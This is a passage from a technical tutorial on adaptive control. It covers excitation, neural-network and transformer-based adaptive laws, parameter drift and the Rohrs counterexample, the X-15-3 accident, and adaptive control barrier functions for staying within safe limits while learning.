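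A reference model lets us quantify this conflict. Let m = 1 and let the command r be a constant R, so that the plant has to hold the value R instead of returning to zero. With only one unknown parameter, a constant signal provides enough excitation, and k now converges to k\*, from which we can calculate a. But when γR² is small, the parameter error eventually shrinks at a rate of only about γR². For γ = 0.1, the error then takes about 9 units of time to shrink by a factor of e at R = 1 and about 1,000 at R = 0.1. With a probing signal small enough to be harmless, the system may therefore learn too slowly for the probing to be useful.

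*Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) shows that the excitation integral is also the curvature of the accumulated prediction loss. With Gaussian noise, this integral is proportional to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much information data contain about a parameter. A penalty on large parameters, or a hard limit on them, keeps the estimate bounded but adds no information, so a steady estimate may depend more on the designer's penalty than on the plant.

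Concurrent learning, which stores past samples and reuses them in the update, reduces the conflict. Patil's version adds the term −cθ̃ᵀGθ̃ to V′, where θ̃ is the parameter error, c is a gain and G sums the information in the stored samples. If G is positive definite, V falls in every parameter direction, even after the plant's signals stop varying. The data then need to be varied only once, a condition known as finite excitation. But the derivation assumes that the stored data are exact and the parameters never change. In a changing environment, old samples bias the learner's estimates toward old parameters, and a learner that discards those samples needs new excitation.

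Another approach is to add exploration noise to the updates. The noise level in *LyLA-Therm* (2025), a neural network controller, depends on the tracking error and the parameter estimates, and it declines as learning progresses.

### Adapting the weights of a neural network

Neural networks break the assumption that unknown parameters enter linearly. Write N(X, θ) for a network with input X and weights θ, θ\* for the best weights, θ̂ for the current ones and θ̃ for the difference θ\* − θ̂. A first-order expansion gives

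N(X, θ\*) − N(X, θ̂) = J(X, θ̂)θ̃ + remainder,

where J is the network's Jacobian, the slope of its output with respect to each weight. J takes the place of the regressor, and the designer chooses the update to cancel its term in V′. The remainder, which grows with the square of the weight error, does not cancel. Nor does the approximation error, the part of the plant that even the best weights miss. With suitable gains and damping on the weight error, the result has the form

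V′ ≤ −λ|ζ|² + ι,

where ζ collects the tracking and weight errors and λ and ι are positive constants. V is certain to fall only while |ζ|² exceeds ι/λ. The errors end up within some bound, and the proof no longer takes them to zero.

Hart, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *System Identification and Control Using Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks without Persistent Excitation*, apply this to all the layers of a network at once, together with concurrent learning. Their plant is x″ = f(x, x′) + u, with f unknown. The controller subtracts the network's estimate of f and adds ordinary feedback. The proof needs the following:

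- The controller measures position and velocity, and f is continuously differentiable.
- The network's activation functions are smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives.
- The reference path, its velocity and its acceleration stay within known bounds.
- The designer confines the weights to a bounded region that contains a single best set of weights.
- The gains are high enough, including those of an observer that estimates acceleration.
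- The initial errors lie inside a set that depends on the gains and bounds.
- From some time onward, the stored samples excite every direction in weight space.

The requirement of a single best set of weights is hard to meet. Hart and colleagues point out that a network that computes w₁w₀x gives the same output if one weight doubles and the other halves. They add a penalty on large weights to help single out one solution, so the designer partly chooses the "true" weights.

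In their simulations, a small network with two neurons per layer learned two different plants while following a circular or a sinusoidal path for 100 seconds. On the circle, the typical tracking error was 0.0144 radians with stored data and 0.0146 without. Stored data reduced the error in the learned function much more, from 1.56 to 0.41 newtons for one plant. Across all cases, this error fell by 40 to 74 per cent, and by 59 to 75 per cent at test points away from the path. The tracking error barely changed because the feedback compensated for most of the error in the learned function. With the gains they used, a constant error of 1.5 newtons in that function would shift the position by only about 0.0025 radians.

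The simulations do not fully meet the proof's conditions. The proof requires the excitation condition to hold continuously from some time onward, but Hart and colleagues report only that both of their update rules met it at least once on the circular path. On the sinusoidal path, one rule did not meet it but still reduced the error in the learned function by 40 and 59 per cent for the two plants. Stored data thus seems to help even where the guarantee does not apply.

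*Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Akbari, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives updates for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. With no training before the flight, a real quadrotor using this method followed a figure of eight for 240 seconds with a typical error of 0.22 metres. Because the plant is subject to random noise, the guarantee is probabilistic. It rests on a lemma that bounds the chance of the Lyapunov function V ever exceeding a given level. This seems too strong when the noise never stops. For the process dx = −x dt + dw, where dw is white noise, V = x² meets the lemma's conditions, yet x² will eventually exceed any level. A bound on the chance at a single moment is reasonable, but a system in use for years needs a bound that accounts for how long it runs.

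Some Lyapunov certificates cover only the learner. Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, proves that the weight error stays bounded while a network learns a plant's dynamics from streaming data. The proof assumes that the plant's state is bounded, which a separate stabilising controller has to ensure. That assumption is reasonable when the aim is to identify a plant that is already under control, but a proof that the learner keeps the plant stable would be circular if it relied on it.

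Persistent excitation also matters for neural networks. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that the tracking error can vanish while the weight error remains, and that approximation error can then make the weights drift.

### An adaptive inner loop around a trained policy

A Lyapunov-derived rule makes the plant follow a reference, but it does not determine which reference is worth following. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error against an objective, can supply one, but the policy is usually trained in simulation, and the real plant may differ. Annaswamy and colleagues combine the two methods. An outer loop runs a policy that they trained in simulation on a nominal model of the plant. An inner loop, the only part that learns after deployment, adapts online so that the real plant follows the path the nominal one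 would have taken under that policy.

The inner loop keeps two copies of its parameter estimates. The first follows the usual update. The second, which the controller uses, moves toward the first at a speed that increases with the size of the regressor. The Lyapunov function V includes an extra term for the gap between the copies, and for suitable gains V′ is at most −|e|². The joint system then stays bounded from any starting point, and the real plant's state converges to the reference.

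This proof keeps the requirements of the general scheme, including a fully measured state and known matrices A and B for the linear part of the plant, and adds others. The nonlinear part must depend only on the state, act through the control channels, and be a sum of known functions with unknown coefficients. Λ must be symmetric and positive definite with norm at most 1, so actuators may lose effectiveness but not gain it. The trained policy must also keep the nominal plant bounded. Training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does not guarantee this, but Annaswamy and colleagues encourage it with large penalties for leaving a specified region.

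The test was a simulated quadrotor landing on a moving platform. A landing counted as a success if, within 10 seconds, the vehicle was within 5 centimetres of the right height and 25 centimetres of the right position, nearly level and moving slowly. When mass, length and inertia varied by up to 25 per cent from their nominal values, the trained policy alone succeeded in 48 per cent of trials, and the combined controller in 82 per cent. A meta-learned policy, which had trained on that same range of variation, did better still, at 88 per cent. The order changed when one propeller suddenly lost thrust, a fault that was not part of the meta-learned policy's training:

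| Thrust lost in one propeller | Trained policy alone | Meta-learned policy | Adaptive inner loop with trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| 10% | 74% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 34% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 14% | 8% | 54% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

The adaptive loop needed no prior exposure to the fault, because a loss of thrust is a change in Λ, which the proof allows for. But the theorem does not strictly cover these flights. Annaswamy and colleagues designed the adaptive part on a linear model and tested it on a nonlinear one, in which tilting the vehicle affects its sideways motion outside the control channels. They also limited the motors' thrust. Under such limits, their guarantee for a plant that is unstable without control holds only from a bounded set of starting conditions.

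Even a flight that met every assumption could fail to land in time, because the theorem guarantees convergence but not how soon it will happen. The reference may also be the wrong one after a fault, because the inner loop makes a damaged quadrotor imitate an intact one. Annaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be the best way to fly it, and they leave the design of a reference that is both stable and optimal for the damaged vehicle to future research.

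## Checking the proof against what the model leaves out

The regulator in the previous section brings x to zero as long as nothing disturbs the plant and the model includes all of the plant's dynamics. Real plants break both conditions. Motors take time to respond, wings and robot arms bend, and sensors pick up hum from the mains. Engineers use the term unmodelled dynamics for behaviour of the real environment that the model omits. An adaptive controller can work well for a long time despite such omissions and then fail, possibly without earlier signs of trouble in its performance.

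### Parameter drift

Take the regulator with a = 1 and a learning rate of 1, and add a constant disturbance of 0.5, such as a steady wind:

x′ = x + u + 0.5, with u = −kx and k′ = x².

With a fixed gain k above 1, x would settle at 0.5/(k − 1), which is never quite zero. The update rule adds x² to the rate of k for as long as x differs from zero, so k never stops rising. Once k changes slowly, we can put the settled value of x into the update rule:

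k′ = 0.25/(k − 1)².

The solution is approximately k = 1 + (0.75t)^(1/3), so the gain k grows roughly as the cube root of time. After 100 time units, k is about 5.2 and x is about 0.12. After 1,000, k is about 10.1 and x is about 0.055. The control action −kx levels off near −0.5, which is enough to cancel the disturbance. An engineer who watches only x and u sees control that keeps improving. This slow, unbounded movement of parameters while performance still looks good is called parameter drift.

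The disturbance breaks the Lyapunov proof by adding 0.5x to V′, which becomes −mx² + 0.5x. This is positive when x is between 0 and 0.5/m. As soon as k exceeds the target gain k\*, x enters this range and V rises from then on.

Drift does no harm in this plant, because every gain above 1 stabilises it. But suppose the control action reaches the plant through two lags that the model omits, each with a time constant of 0.1. With k fixed, the characteristic equation becomes

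(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + k = 0,

or 0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0. By the Routh–Hurwitz test, the loop is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. The drifting gain passes 16.2 after about 4,700 time units. Then x begins to oscillate with a period of about 0.7, and because a larger x makes k rise faster, the oscillation drives the gain still further out of range. A trial that stopped at 4,000 time units would have ended with x at 0.035, its best value so far.

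A smaller disturbance only postpones the failure. The time to reach 16.2 is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, so halving the disturbance quadruples that time. Even a disturbance that eventually fades can cause the failure. In *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, Nguyen constructs one for this kind of regulator that makes x equal to (1 + t)^(−5/12). Although x goes to zero, the integral of x² diverges, so the gain's magnitude grows without bound. With a learning rate of 10, x falls from 1 to 0.03 over 5,000 time units while the gain's magnitude reaches about 188.

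### The Rohrs counterexample

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) tested adaptive controllers on plants with dynamics that the controllers' stability proofs exclude. The proofs all require the designer to know the plant's relative degree, the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros, which determines how steeply its response falls off at high frequencies. For the simplest controllers, this knowledge lets the designer keep the phase lag in the error equation within 90 degrees at every frequency. Real plants almost always have extra lag at high frequencies, which pushes the total past 90 degrees there.

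Their plant is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

and the designer knows only about the first factor. The second is well damped and about fifteen times faster, the sort of detail an engineer would normally feel free to ignore. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller applies u = kᵣr − Ky, where r is the command and y the measured output, and adapts both gains. If the first factor were the whole plant, kᵣ = 1.5 and K = 1 would match the model exactly. With the second factor included, the Routh–Hurwitz test shows that a fixed K keeps the loop stable only up to about 17. At that limit the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

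All the simulations below start from kᵣ = 1.14 and K = 0.65, where the frozen system is stable.

| Command r | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then instability |
| 0 | 3 | slow drift, then instability |

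Rohrs and colleagues trace these failures to two mechanisms, one of which depends on phase. The update rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and integrates the product, and the controller then multiplies the result by the same signal. If the error and the signal contain a sinusoid of the same frequency, their product usually has a constant part, so the integral grows steadily, and the controller's response to that frequency grows without limit. At 16.1 radians per second the plant's response lags by half a cycle, so each correction pushes in the wrong direction. The loop then becomes violently unstable while both gains are still well inside the range that would be stable if they stopped changing. At 8 radians per second the lag is about 130 degrees for the starting gains, and the system seemed to settle, but that run lasted only 20 seconds and the drift failures took hundreds.

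The other mechanism is drift. The measured output and the error both contain whatever remains of the disturbance, so their product contains its square, which never averages to zero and keeps K rising. For the constant disturbance of 3, the measured output settles at 3/(1 + 2K), which gives K′ = 9/(1 + 2K)². K then grows as the cube root of time, as in the small example, and reaches the stability limit in about 800 seconds. Filtering the output does not prevent the drift. Rohrs and colleagues found that, with a constant command, a sinusoidal disturbance caused drift at every frequency they tried.

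Researchers disagreed about what follows from these results. In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded that the algorithms could not be used for practical control, because the physical system would eventually become unstable. The 1985 version is narrower, warning against using the algorithms exactly as published on plants with unmodelled dynamics and recommending them only where engineers can guarantee stable control by other means, such as a backup controller. It adds that enough excitation might overcome some of the problems, though perhaps only for extremely small modelling errors.

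Anderson replied, in the 2005 review of such failures, that the experiment showed that the published theorems did not apply to these plants, not that adaptive control was impossible. This is logically correct, since no theorem guaranteed stability for a plant like this one. But every physical plant has some unmodelled dynamics, and the original proofs don't show how much an adaptive controller can tolerate, so the reply offers little reassurance to someone who wants to rely on a theorem.

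In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström doubts that their argument from unlimited gain captures the whole problem, and attributes it to the data instead. A constant command varies only enough to determine one parameter, but the controller adjusts two. In this plant, the output matches a constant command whenever kᵣ = 0.5 + K. The intended gains, kᵣ = 1.5 and K = 1, satisfy this equation, but so do 10.5 and 10, and 17.5 and 17, where the loop is about to oscillate. All these pairs give zero error, so a disturbance can push the gains along the line kᵣ = 0.5 + K without increasing the average error.

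According to Åström, a sinusoidal command solves the problem by determining both gains, provided that its frequency is low enough and its amplitude is large enough to outweigh the disturbances. The frequency condition is essential because the command that destabilised the loop at 16.1 radians per second also counts as persistently exciting by the usual definition. Its energy is at a frequency where the model is wrong, so the learner fits its parameters to the model's error. Before choosing a probing signal, an analyst therefore needs to know roughly where the model stops being accurate, but not the exact form of the unmodelled dynamics.

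### Bursting, and models that hold only nearby

Some adaptive systems show bursting, in which they run steadily for a long time, oscillate violently for a moment and then settle by themselves. This happens when constant or very small signals let the parameters drift until the loop loses stability. The resulting oscillation provides the data that the learner needs to correct itself.

A plant with two unknown numbers is enough to show how. Let

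x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t), with a = 1.2 and b = 1,

and suppose the controller has been applying u = −0.7x, so each value of x is half the previous one. However long the learner watches, these data determine only that a − 0.7b = 0.5. The true values satisfy this equation, but so do estimates of 0.675 for a and 0.25 for b, which predict every observation perfectly. Noise, rounding or a penalty on large parameters can move the estimates along this line at no cost in accuracy.

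If the learner now uses those estimates to redesign the controller to bring x to zero in one step, it chooses u = −2.7x. On the real plant this gives x(t+1) = −1.5x(t), so x changes sign and grows in magnitude by half at every step. But the new data also give a second equation, a − 2.7b = −1.5. Combined with the old one, it yields a = 1.2 and b = 1, and the next redesign works. Once x is small again and the controller is constant, the data no longer determine the estimates, so they can drift and the cycle can repeat. To an operator, the episode would look like an isolated incident with no outside cause. How large x becomes depends on how quickly the learner reacts.

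Recovery also requires the oscillation to push the parameters back in the right direction. In the experiment of Rohrs and colleagues, the square of the oscillation instead raises K further, and the loop never recovers.

The same example shows why a model identified under one controller can mislead about another. Suppose an estimate b̂, with its matching estimate of a, fits all the data collected under a gain K₀. Under a different gain K, the predicted factor by which x changes at each step is wrong by

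(b − b̂)(K − K₀).

With b̂ = 0.25, the error is 0.075 if the gain moves from 0.7 to 0.8, but 1.5 if it moves to 2.7. The model can fit the existing data well however large b − b̂ is, so collecting more data under the same controller does not help. A designer can change the controller in small steps and identify the plant again after each one. If the designer knows that b̂ is within 1 of b, a step of 0.1 in the gain can make the prediction wrong by at most 0.1. Alternatively, the designer can add a probing signal to u so that u no longer has a fixed relation to x.

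Unmodelled dynamics make this worse, because a higher gain makes the loop respond at higher frequencies. In the drift example, the actuator lags have little effect at a gain of 3 and are hard to see in data from that period, but they determine whether the system is stable at a gain of 17. A model fitted at the lower gain could pass every validation test on fresh data from the same controller and still wrongly predict stability at 17.

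### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew between 1959 and 1968. Of the three aircraft, only the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up while descending from high altitude, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

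The MH-96 had no stability proof for the accident to contradict, but it did rest on an assumption about the plant. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the controller compared the aircraft's rotation with that of a reference model and multiplied the difference by an adjustable gain. It raised this gain until the loop began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset amplitude. The controller thus used the small oscillation to measure how close the loop was to instability. The method gave nearly the same response at all aerodynamic flight conditions without accurate prior knowledge of the aerodynamics. Pilots preferred the X-15-3 to the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

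Slack in the mechanical controls and saturation in the electronics could both hide the oscillation. At high altitude, where the control surfaces had almost no effect, the gain rose to its maximum. The surfaces became effective again on the way down and the gain should have fallen, but the slack absorbed small movements, so no oscillation appeared and the gain stayed too high. Saturation occurred when large commands from the pilot exceeded the limits of the electronics. This masked the signals that the gain changer monitored, so the gain rose past its critical value. The loop then oscillated until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, after which the oscillation sustained itself. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could remove control in the other, which had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll on two flights. NASA reports that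 the gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without consequence.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight second by second. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcing in the motor of an experimental probe disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of the pitch and roll dampers. Ground control replied that the flight looked good. Meanwhile the aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel, and eight seconds after the disturbance ended Adams reported a spin. After three revolutions the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started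 to break up.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they trace the accident to management's failure to require environmental testing of the experimental equipment. They also fault the aircraft's design and ground control for not alerting Adams to the danger. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction, and that disengaging the MH-96 at the switch to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* likewise says that the electrical fault initiated the accident and the adaptive controller contributed to it.

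A different explanation comes from a 2008 simulation. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky modelled the aircraft in six degrees of freedom with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface for pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and spun, and the adaptive gain went into a repeating oscillation.

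The 80 per cent loss is a hypothesis, although the resemblance is striking. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data and worked from the radio transcript. They say the electrical disturbance could have caused a loss of this kind. The simulation also does not reproduce the recovery from the spin. On the real flight, the final oscillation began after that recovery, so the simulation does not test how that oscillation started. Orr, Statler and Barshi, who used reconstructed flight data, describe a combination of power, flight control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions.

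Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. It completed the manoeuvre despite the same loss of effectiveness, and they conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation does not support so broad a claim. The new controller's design model includes an unknown loss of control effectiveness and known actuator limits, so the design already allowed for the simulated fault. The test did not include false instrument readings or a pilot acting on them. The later *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is more careful and examines how the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

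### Repairs to the update rule

Engineers have several ways to stop drift, and most either limit the parameters or add damping to the update. Nguyen notes that these changes give up the goal of driving the error exactly to zero, and that they reduce the problems but do not entirely remove them when the designer does not fully know the nature of the uncertainty. The drift example, with a disturbance of 0.5 and a stability limit of 16.2, shows the drawbacks of each method.

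A dead zone stops the update whenever the error is small. If k changes only while |x| exceeds 0.1, k stops at 6 and x stays at 0.1. The designer has to know how large the disturbance can be, because with this threshold a disturbance above about 1.5 would still carry k past 16.2. The dead zone also keeps the learner from correcting small errors caused by wrong parameters.

Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. With a cap of 9, k stops there and x settles at about 0.06. To choose the cap, the designer needs to know where the right parameters could lie. If a could be anything from 1 to 3, the cap has to be above 3 for the controller to be able to stabilise the worst plant, and below 9.8, where the actuator lags would destabilise that plant. For a wider range of plants, there may be no suitable cap.

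Leakage pulls the parameters back toward zero, or toward some other value that the designer trusts. In the drift example the update becomes

k′ = x² − 0.01k,

and k settles near 3.6, with x at about 0.19. This requires no exact bound on the disturbance, but it has a cost when there is none. Without the disturbance, x = 0 is no longer a stable outcome, because k keeps leaking away until it falls below 1, where it can no longer stabilise the plant. The system settles at x = 0.1 and k = 1 instead.

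It also bursts on the way there. Starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the gain rises to about 2.4 and x falls practically to zero. x stays there for about 90 time units while the gain leaks away. The plant then becomes unstable again, but x is so small that its growth isn't visible until about time 210, when it shoots up to 0.7. Later bursts are smaller. In a real system, noise would keep x from becoming so small, so the first burst would come sooner.

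A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error. With k′ = x² − 0.01|x|k, the gain settles at about 7.6 under the disturbance. Without the disturbance, x goes to zero, because the leak stops when the error does. Nguyen compares e-modification with ordinary leakage on an unstable plant that should settle at 1. Ordinary leakage brought it to 1.28 and e-modification to 1.00, but e-modification also produced oscillations whose frequency and amplitude changed when the command doubled. Nguyen's own method, which makes the damping grow with the square of the state, settled at 1.5 but tolerated a delay of up to 0.28 seconds. At the same fast learning rate, a delay of 0.002 seconds destabilised the unmodified controller.

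These repairs come with proofs of boundedness, and what a proof covers depends on the kind of thing the model leaves out. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues show in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that leakage works for a disturbance with a limit, known or unknown, because it damps the parameter error. This gives the same kind of bound as the neural network proofs in the previous section.

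Unmodelled dynamics are harder, because they respond to the control action and have no limit that the designer can state in advance. Matsutani and colleagues therefore use projection, which bounds the parameters whatever the error does. The system then behaves like a linear one with changing but limited gains. They prove that it stays bounded from any starting state of the plant if

4·βₘ·βη·θmax·λmax < 1.

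Here θmax is the cap on the feedback parameters and λmax is the largest possible control effectiveness. βη measures the unmodelled dynamics, and is larger when they respond strongly to the control action or die out slowly. βₘ is the corresponding measure for the control channel and the reference model. Doubling the cap halves the largest βη the proof allows, so giving the learner more freedom leaves less room for modelling error. The condition is also strict, because for a time delay, approximated as a form of unmodelled dynamics, it essentially requires the plant to be stable without any control. This excludes the plant in the drift example.

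Adding excitation changes the data but not the update rule. Suppose the controller in the drift example has to follow the reference model xₘ′ = −xₘ + R for a constant command R, with the matching update k′ = x(x − xₘ). The disturbance remains, but k now settles at 2 + 0.5/R, where 2 is the correct gain. It settles at 2.5 when R is 1, and at 7 when R is 0.1. If R is below about 0.035, the command is too weak and k again passes 16.2. For systems with more parameters, Rohrs and colleagues say that the probing signal must be strong enough to swamp the disturbance, and that there were not yet practical guidelines for choosing one. The signal also moves the plant away from its desired state, which may not be acceptable for a patient or a power grid.

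The simplest repair is to switch learning off when the data are poor. Åström recommends monitoring the excitation and, when the excitation is too low, either adding perturbations or stopping the adaptation. His rule is "don't fit a model to bad data". A frozen gain cannot drift, and engineers can check the frozen system by ordinary methods, but a frozen gain also cannot follow a plant that changes. If k stays at 2.5 and a rises from 1 to 3, x grows without limit, although a gain of 5 would still stabilise the plant. The growing error would provide the excitation needed to resume learning, but only after the system had become unstable.

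## Keeping the system within safe limits while it learns

The repairs in the previous section keep the parameters bounded, but a bounded system can still break a safety limit before it settles. For example, the slow regulator's state could reach ten times its starting value even with a valid stability proof. Barrier functions address this by restricting the action at every moment, whatever the learner is doing.

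### The barrier condition and the filter

The barrier condition limits how fast the margin h, which is zero on the edge of the safe set, may shrink:

h′ ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin then stays above h(0)e^(−κt), so it never reaches zero. Any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace κh.

Take the plant x′ = θx + u, with the limit that x must be at most 2. With h = 2 − x and κ = 1, the condition becomes

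x′ ≤ 2 − x.

The state may rise at a rate of up to 2 at x = 0 and up to 0.1 at x = 1.9, but it must not rise at x = 2.

A filter between the controller and the plant enforces the condition. It takes the proposed action and applies the closest action that satisfies the inequality. For this plant, that is the smaller of the proposed action and 2 − x − θx. With several controls, the filter solves a small quadratic program at each step. The filter's safety proof doesn't depend on the controller, so it still holds however the learner changes its policy.

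The condition is useful only if some available action satisfies it. Suppose θ = 1.1 and the actuator can't push harder than 2 in either direction. At x = 2 the condition requires u to be at most −2.2, which the actuator can't produce, so x will cross the limit. The largest x that this actuator can hold is 2/1.1, or about 1.82, and the designer has to shrink the safe set accordingly.

The action u must also appear in h′. If u sets an acceleration and the limit is on position, h′ contains only the speed. The designer can then also limit the speed by requiring 2 − x − x′ ≥ 0. This condition implies the original one, and the rate of change of 2 − x − x′ contains u.

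### The cost of an unknown parameter

The filter needs θ to compute the largest safe action. At x = 1.9, the rule requires 1.9θ + u ≤ 0.1. If the designer knows only that θ is at most 2, u must be at most −3.7. Learning that θ is at most 1.1 raises that limit to −1.99.

Suppose the true θ is 1 and the controller always pushes x upward as hard as the filter allows. With the bound of 2, the plant follows x′ = 2 − 2x and settles at x = 1, using only half of the permitted range. With the bound of 1.1, it settles at 1.82. Keeping the bound of 2 but raising κ to 10 also gives 1.82, but it lets x approach the limit ten times as fast, which leaves less room for delays.

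Using a best guess in place of a bound is not safe. If the filter uses the guess θ = 0.5, the plant follows x′ = 2 − 0.5x, and x passes the limit as it approaches 4. Learning might correct the guess in time, but the barrier condition alone does not guarantee that it will.

### Adaptive barriers

A safety guarantee for this case comes from Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*. They subtract the squared parameter error from the margin, much as a Lyapunov proof adds it to the energy. For the example plant, with estimate θ̂ and learning rate γ,

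H = (2 − x) − (θ − θ̂)²/(2γ).

With the update θ̂′ = γx, the unknown θ cancels and H′ = −θ̂x − u. The filter can therefore keep H from falling by requiring u ≤ −θ̂x. If H starts at zero or above, x never exceeds 2.

To guarantee this starting condition, γ must be at least c²/(2h(0)), where c is an upper bound on the initial parameter error. Suppose θ lies between 0.5 and 2, the first estimate of θ is 0.5, and x starts at 1. Then c is 1.5 and γ must be at least 1.125. At that rate, if θ is 2 and the controller always pushes upward, x peaks at exactly 2.

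If θ is 1, x peaks at 1.11 and then falls to zero, while θ̂ climbs to 2.58. The estimate rises whenever x is positive, even after it has passed the true value. When the safe set does not depend on the parameters, such updates always move the estimate toward values that predict a faster loss of margin. This makes the filter more cautious but does not identify the plant.

Taylor and Ames show that replacing the strict condition with the usual −κh does not work, using the plant x′ = θ + u with the limits −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The controller can't compute H, because H contains the unknown error, so it uses the larger quantity h and allows the margin to shrink too fast. With the values in their simulation, the joint system is a van der Pol oscillator, which sustains its own oscillation, and x eventually swings to about 1.16 in each direction, outside the limits. Changing γ alters the period but hardly affects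 the size of the swing.

One remedy is to make the barrier flat except in a zone near the edge, so that the restriction and the learning start only there. A narrow zone requires fast learning. In the example plant, a zone of width 0.1 requires the learning rate γ to be at least about 113.

Taylor and Ames tested this on a simulated car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car ahead. The initial estimates of its friction parameters were ten times too high. A simple speed controller broke the limit on its own but stayed within it when the adaptive filter was added. A non-adaptive barrier combined with a non-adaptive tracking rule neither kept the car safe nor reached the desired speed. The best version used separate friction estimates for tracking and safety, because the two update rules can conflict.

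### Shrinking the safe set, and then the uncertainty

Lopez, Slotine and How (2020), in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a filter that switches on at the edge of a zone can make the action switch rapidly back and forth (chatter). They instead keep the system inside a slightly smaller safe set and let it approach its edge. The designer must know a range that contains the parameters. If the parameter estimates can be off by at most E, the set shrinks by a margin of E²/(2γ), where γ is the adaptation gain.

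In the example plant, E is 1.5, so a margin of 0.1 requires a γ of only about 11. Faster learning reduces the margin further but brings the usual problems of fast adaptation. Because the margin depends on the square of E, halving the uncertainty reduces the margin as much as quadrupling the learning rate.

The update still pushes θ̂ toward the cautious end of its range. With γ = 10 and a true θ of 1, θ̂ climbs to 2 and x settles at 0.94, slightly worse than the 1.00 reached with the plain worst-case filter. To do better, the system has to narrow that range.

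Lopez and colleagues narrow the range of possible parameter values with set-membership identification, which discards every value that the data contradict by more than a fixed tolerance. If measurements of x′ are accurate to within 0.1, one reading at x = 1 determines θ to within 0.1, but a reading at x = 0.1 determines it only to within 1. The range can only shrink, and they prove that the system stays safe while this happens.

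In a simulation, an aircraft flew a half loop with a pitch-rate limit of 50 degrees per second and two unknown aerodynamic parameters. With set-membership identification, the aircraft reached 97.9 per cent of the permitted rate, and the ranges of possible values for the two parameters shrank by 63.0 and 90.5 per cent. Without it, the new barrier was about as cautious as the earlier adaptive one, though it did not chatter. When the aircraft followed a gentle oscillation instead, the ranges shrank by only 16.5 and 77.3 per cent, because the motion revealed less about the first parameter. The aircraft therefore stays safe even when its motion reveals little about the parameters, but the gain in performance depends on how much the motion reveals.

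The problem is harder when the safe set itself depends on the unknown parameters, which can happen when the unknown forces do not act through the control channels. Each change in the parameter estimate then moves the edge of the set, possibly past the current state. The earlier methods handle this by designing the barrier for a modified plant, but the design is difficult because that plant depends on the barrier itself.

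Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, let the designer build one barrier for each possible parameter value, as though that value were known. The boundary of the safe set then moves as the parameter estimate changes, so their method adjusts the learning rate to compensate. It raises the rate when a change in the estimate would reduce the safety margin, and can lower the rate or keep it the same when the change would increase the margin.

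This again requires a known, bounded range of parameters. The guarantee also applies to the safe set for the current estimate, so every set in the family must lie within the real physical limits. The designer can add damping to keep the learning rate from growing too large, but the system may then leave the safe set by a bounded amount. Lopez and Slotine give proofs but no simulations, and leave experiments to future work.

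### Using the tracking error or the prediction error

A system can also become less cautious without identifying its parameters. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) uses the gap between the plant and its reference model as the safety buffer. This gap shrinks to zero even if the parameter estimates stay wrong. In the example, if the plant is 0.3 above the model, the model has to stay at or below 1.7. As the gap closes, the buffer shrinks to a small tolerance chosen by the designer. In a digital controller, this tolerance has to cover the margin that the system could lose between two samples.

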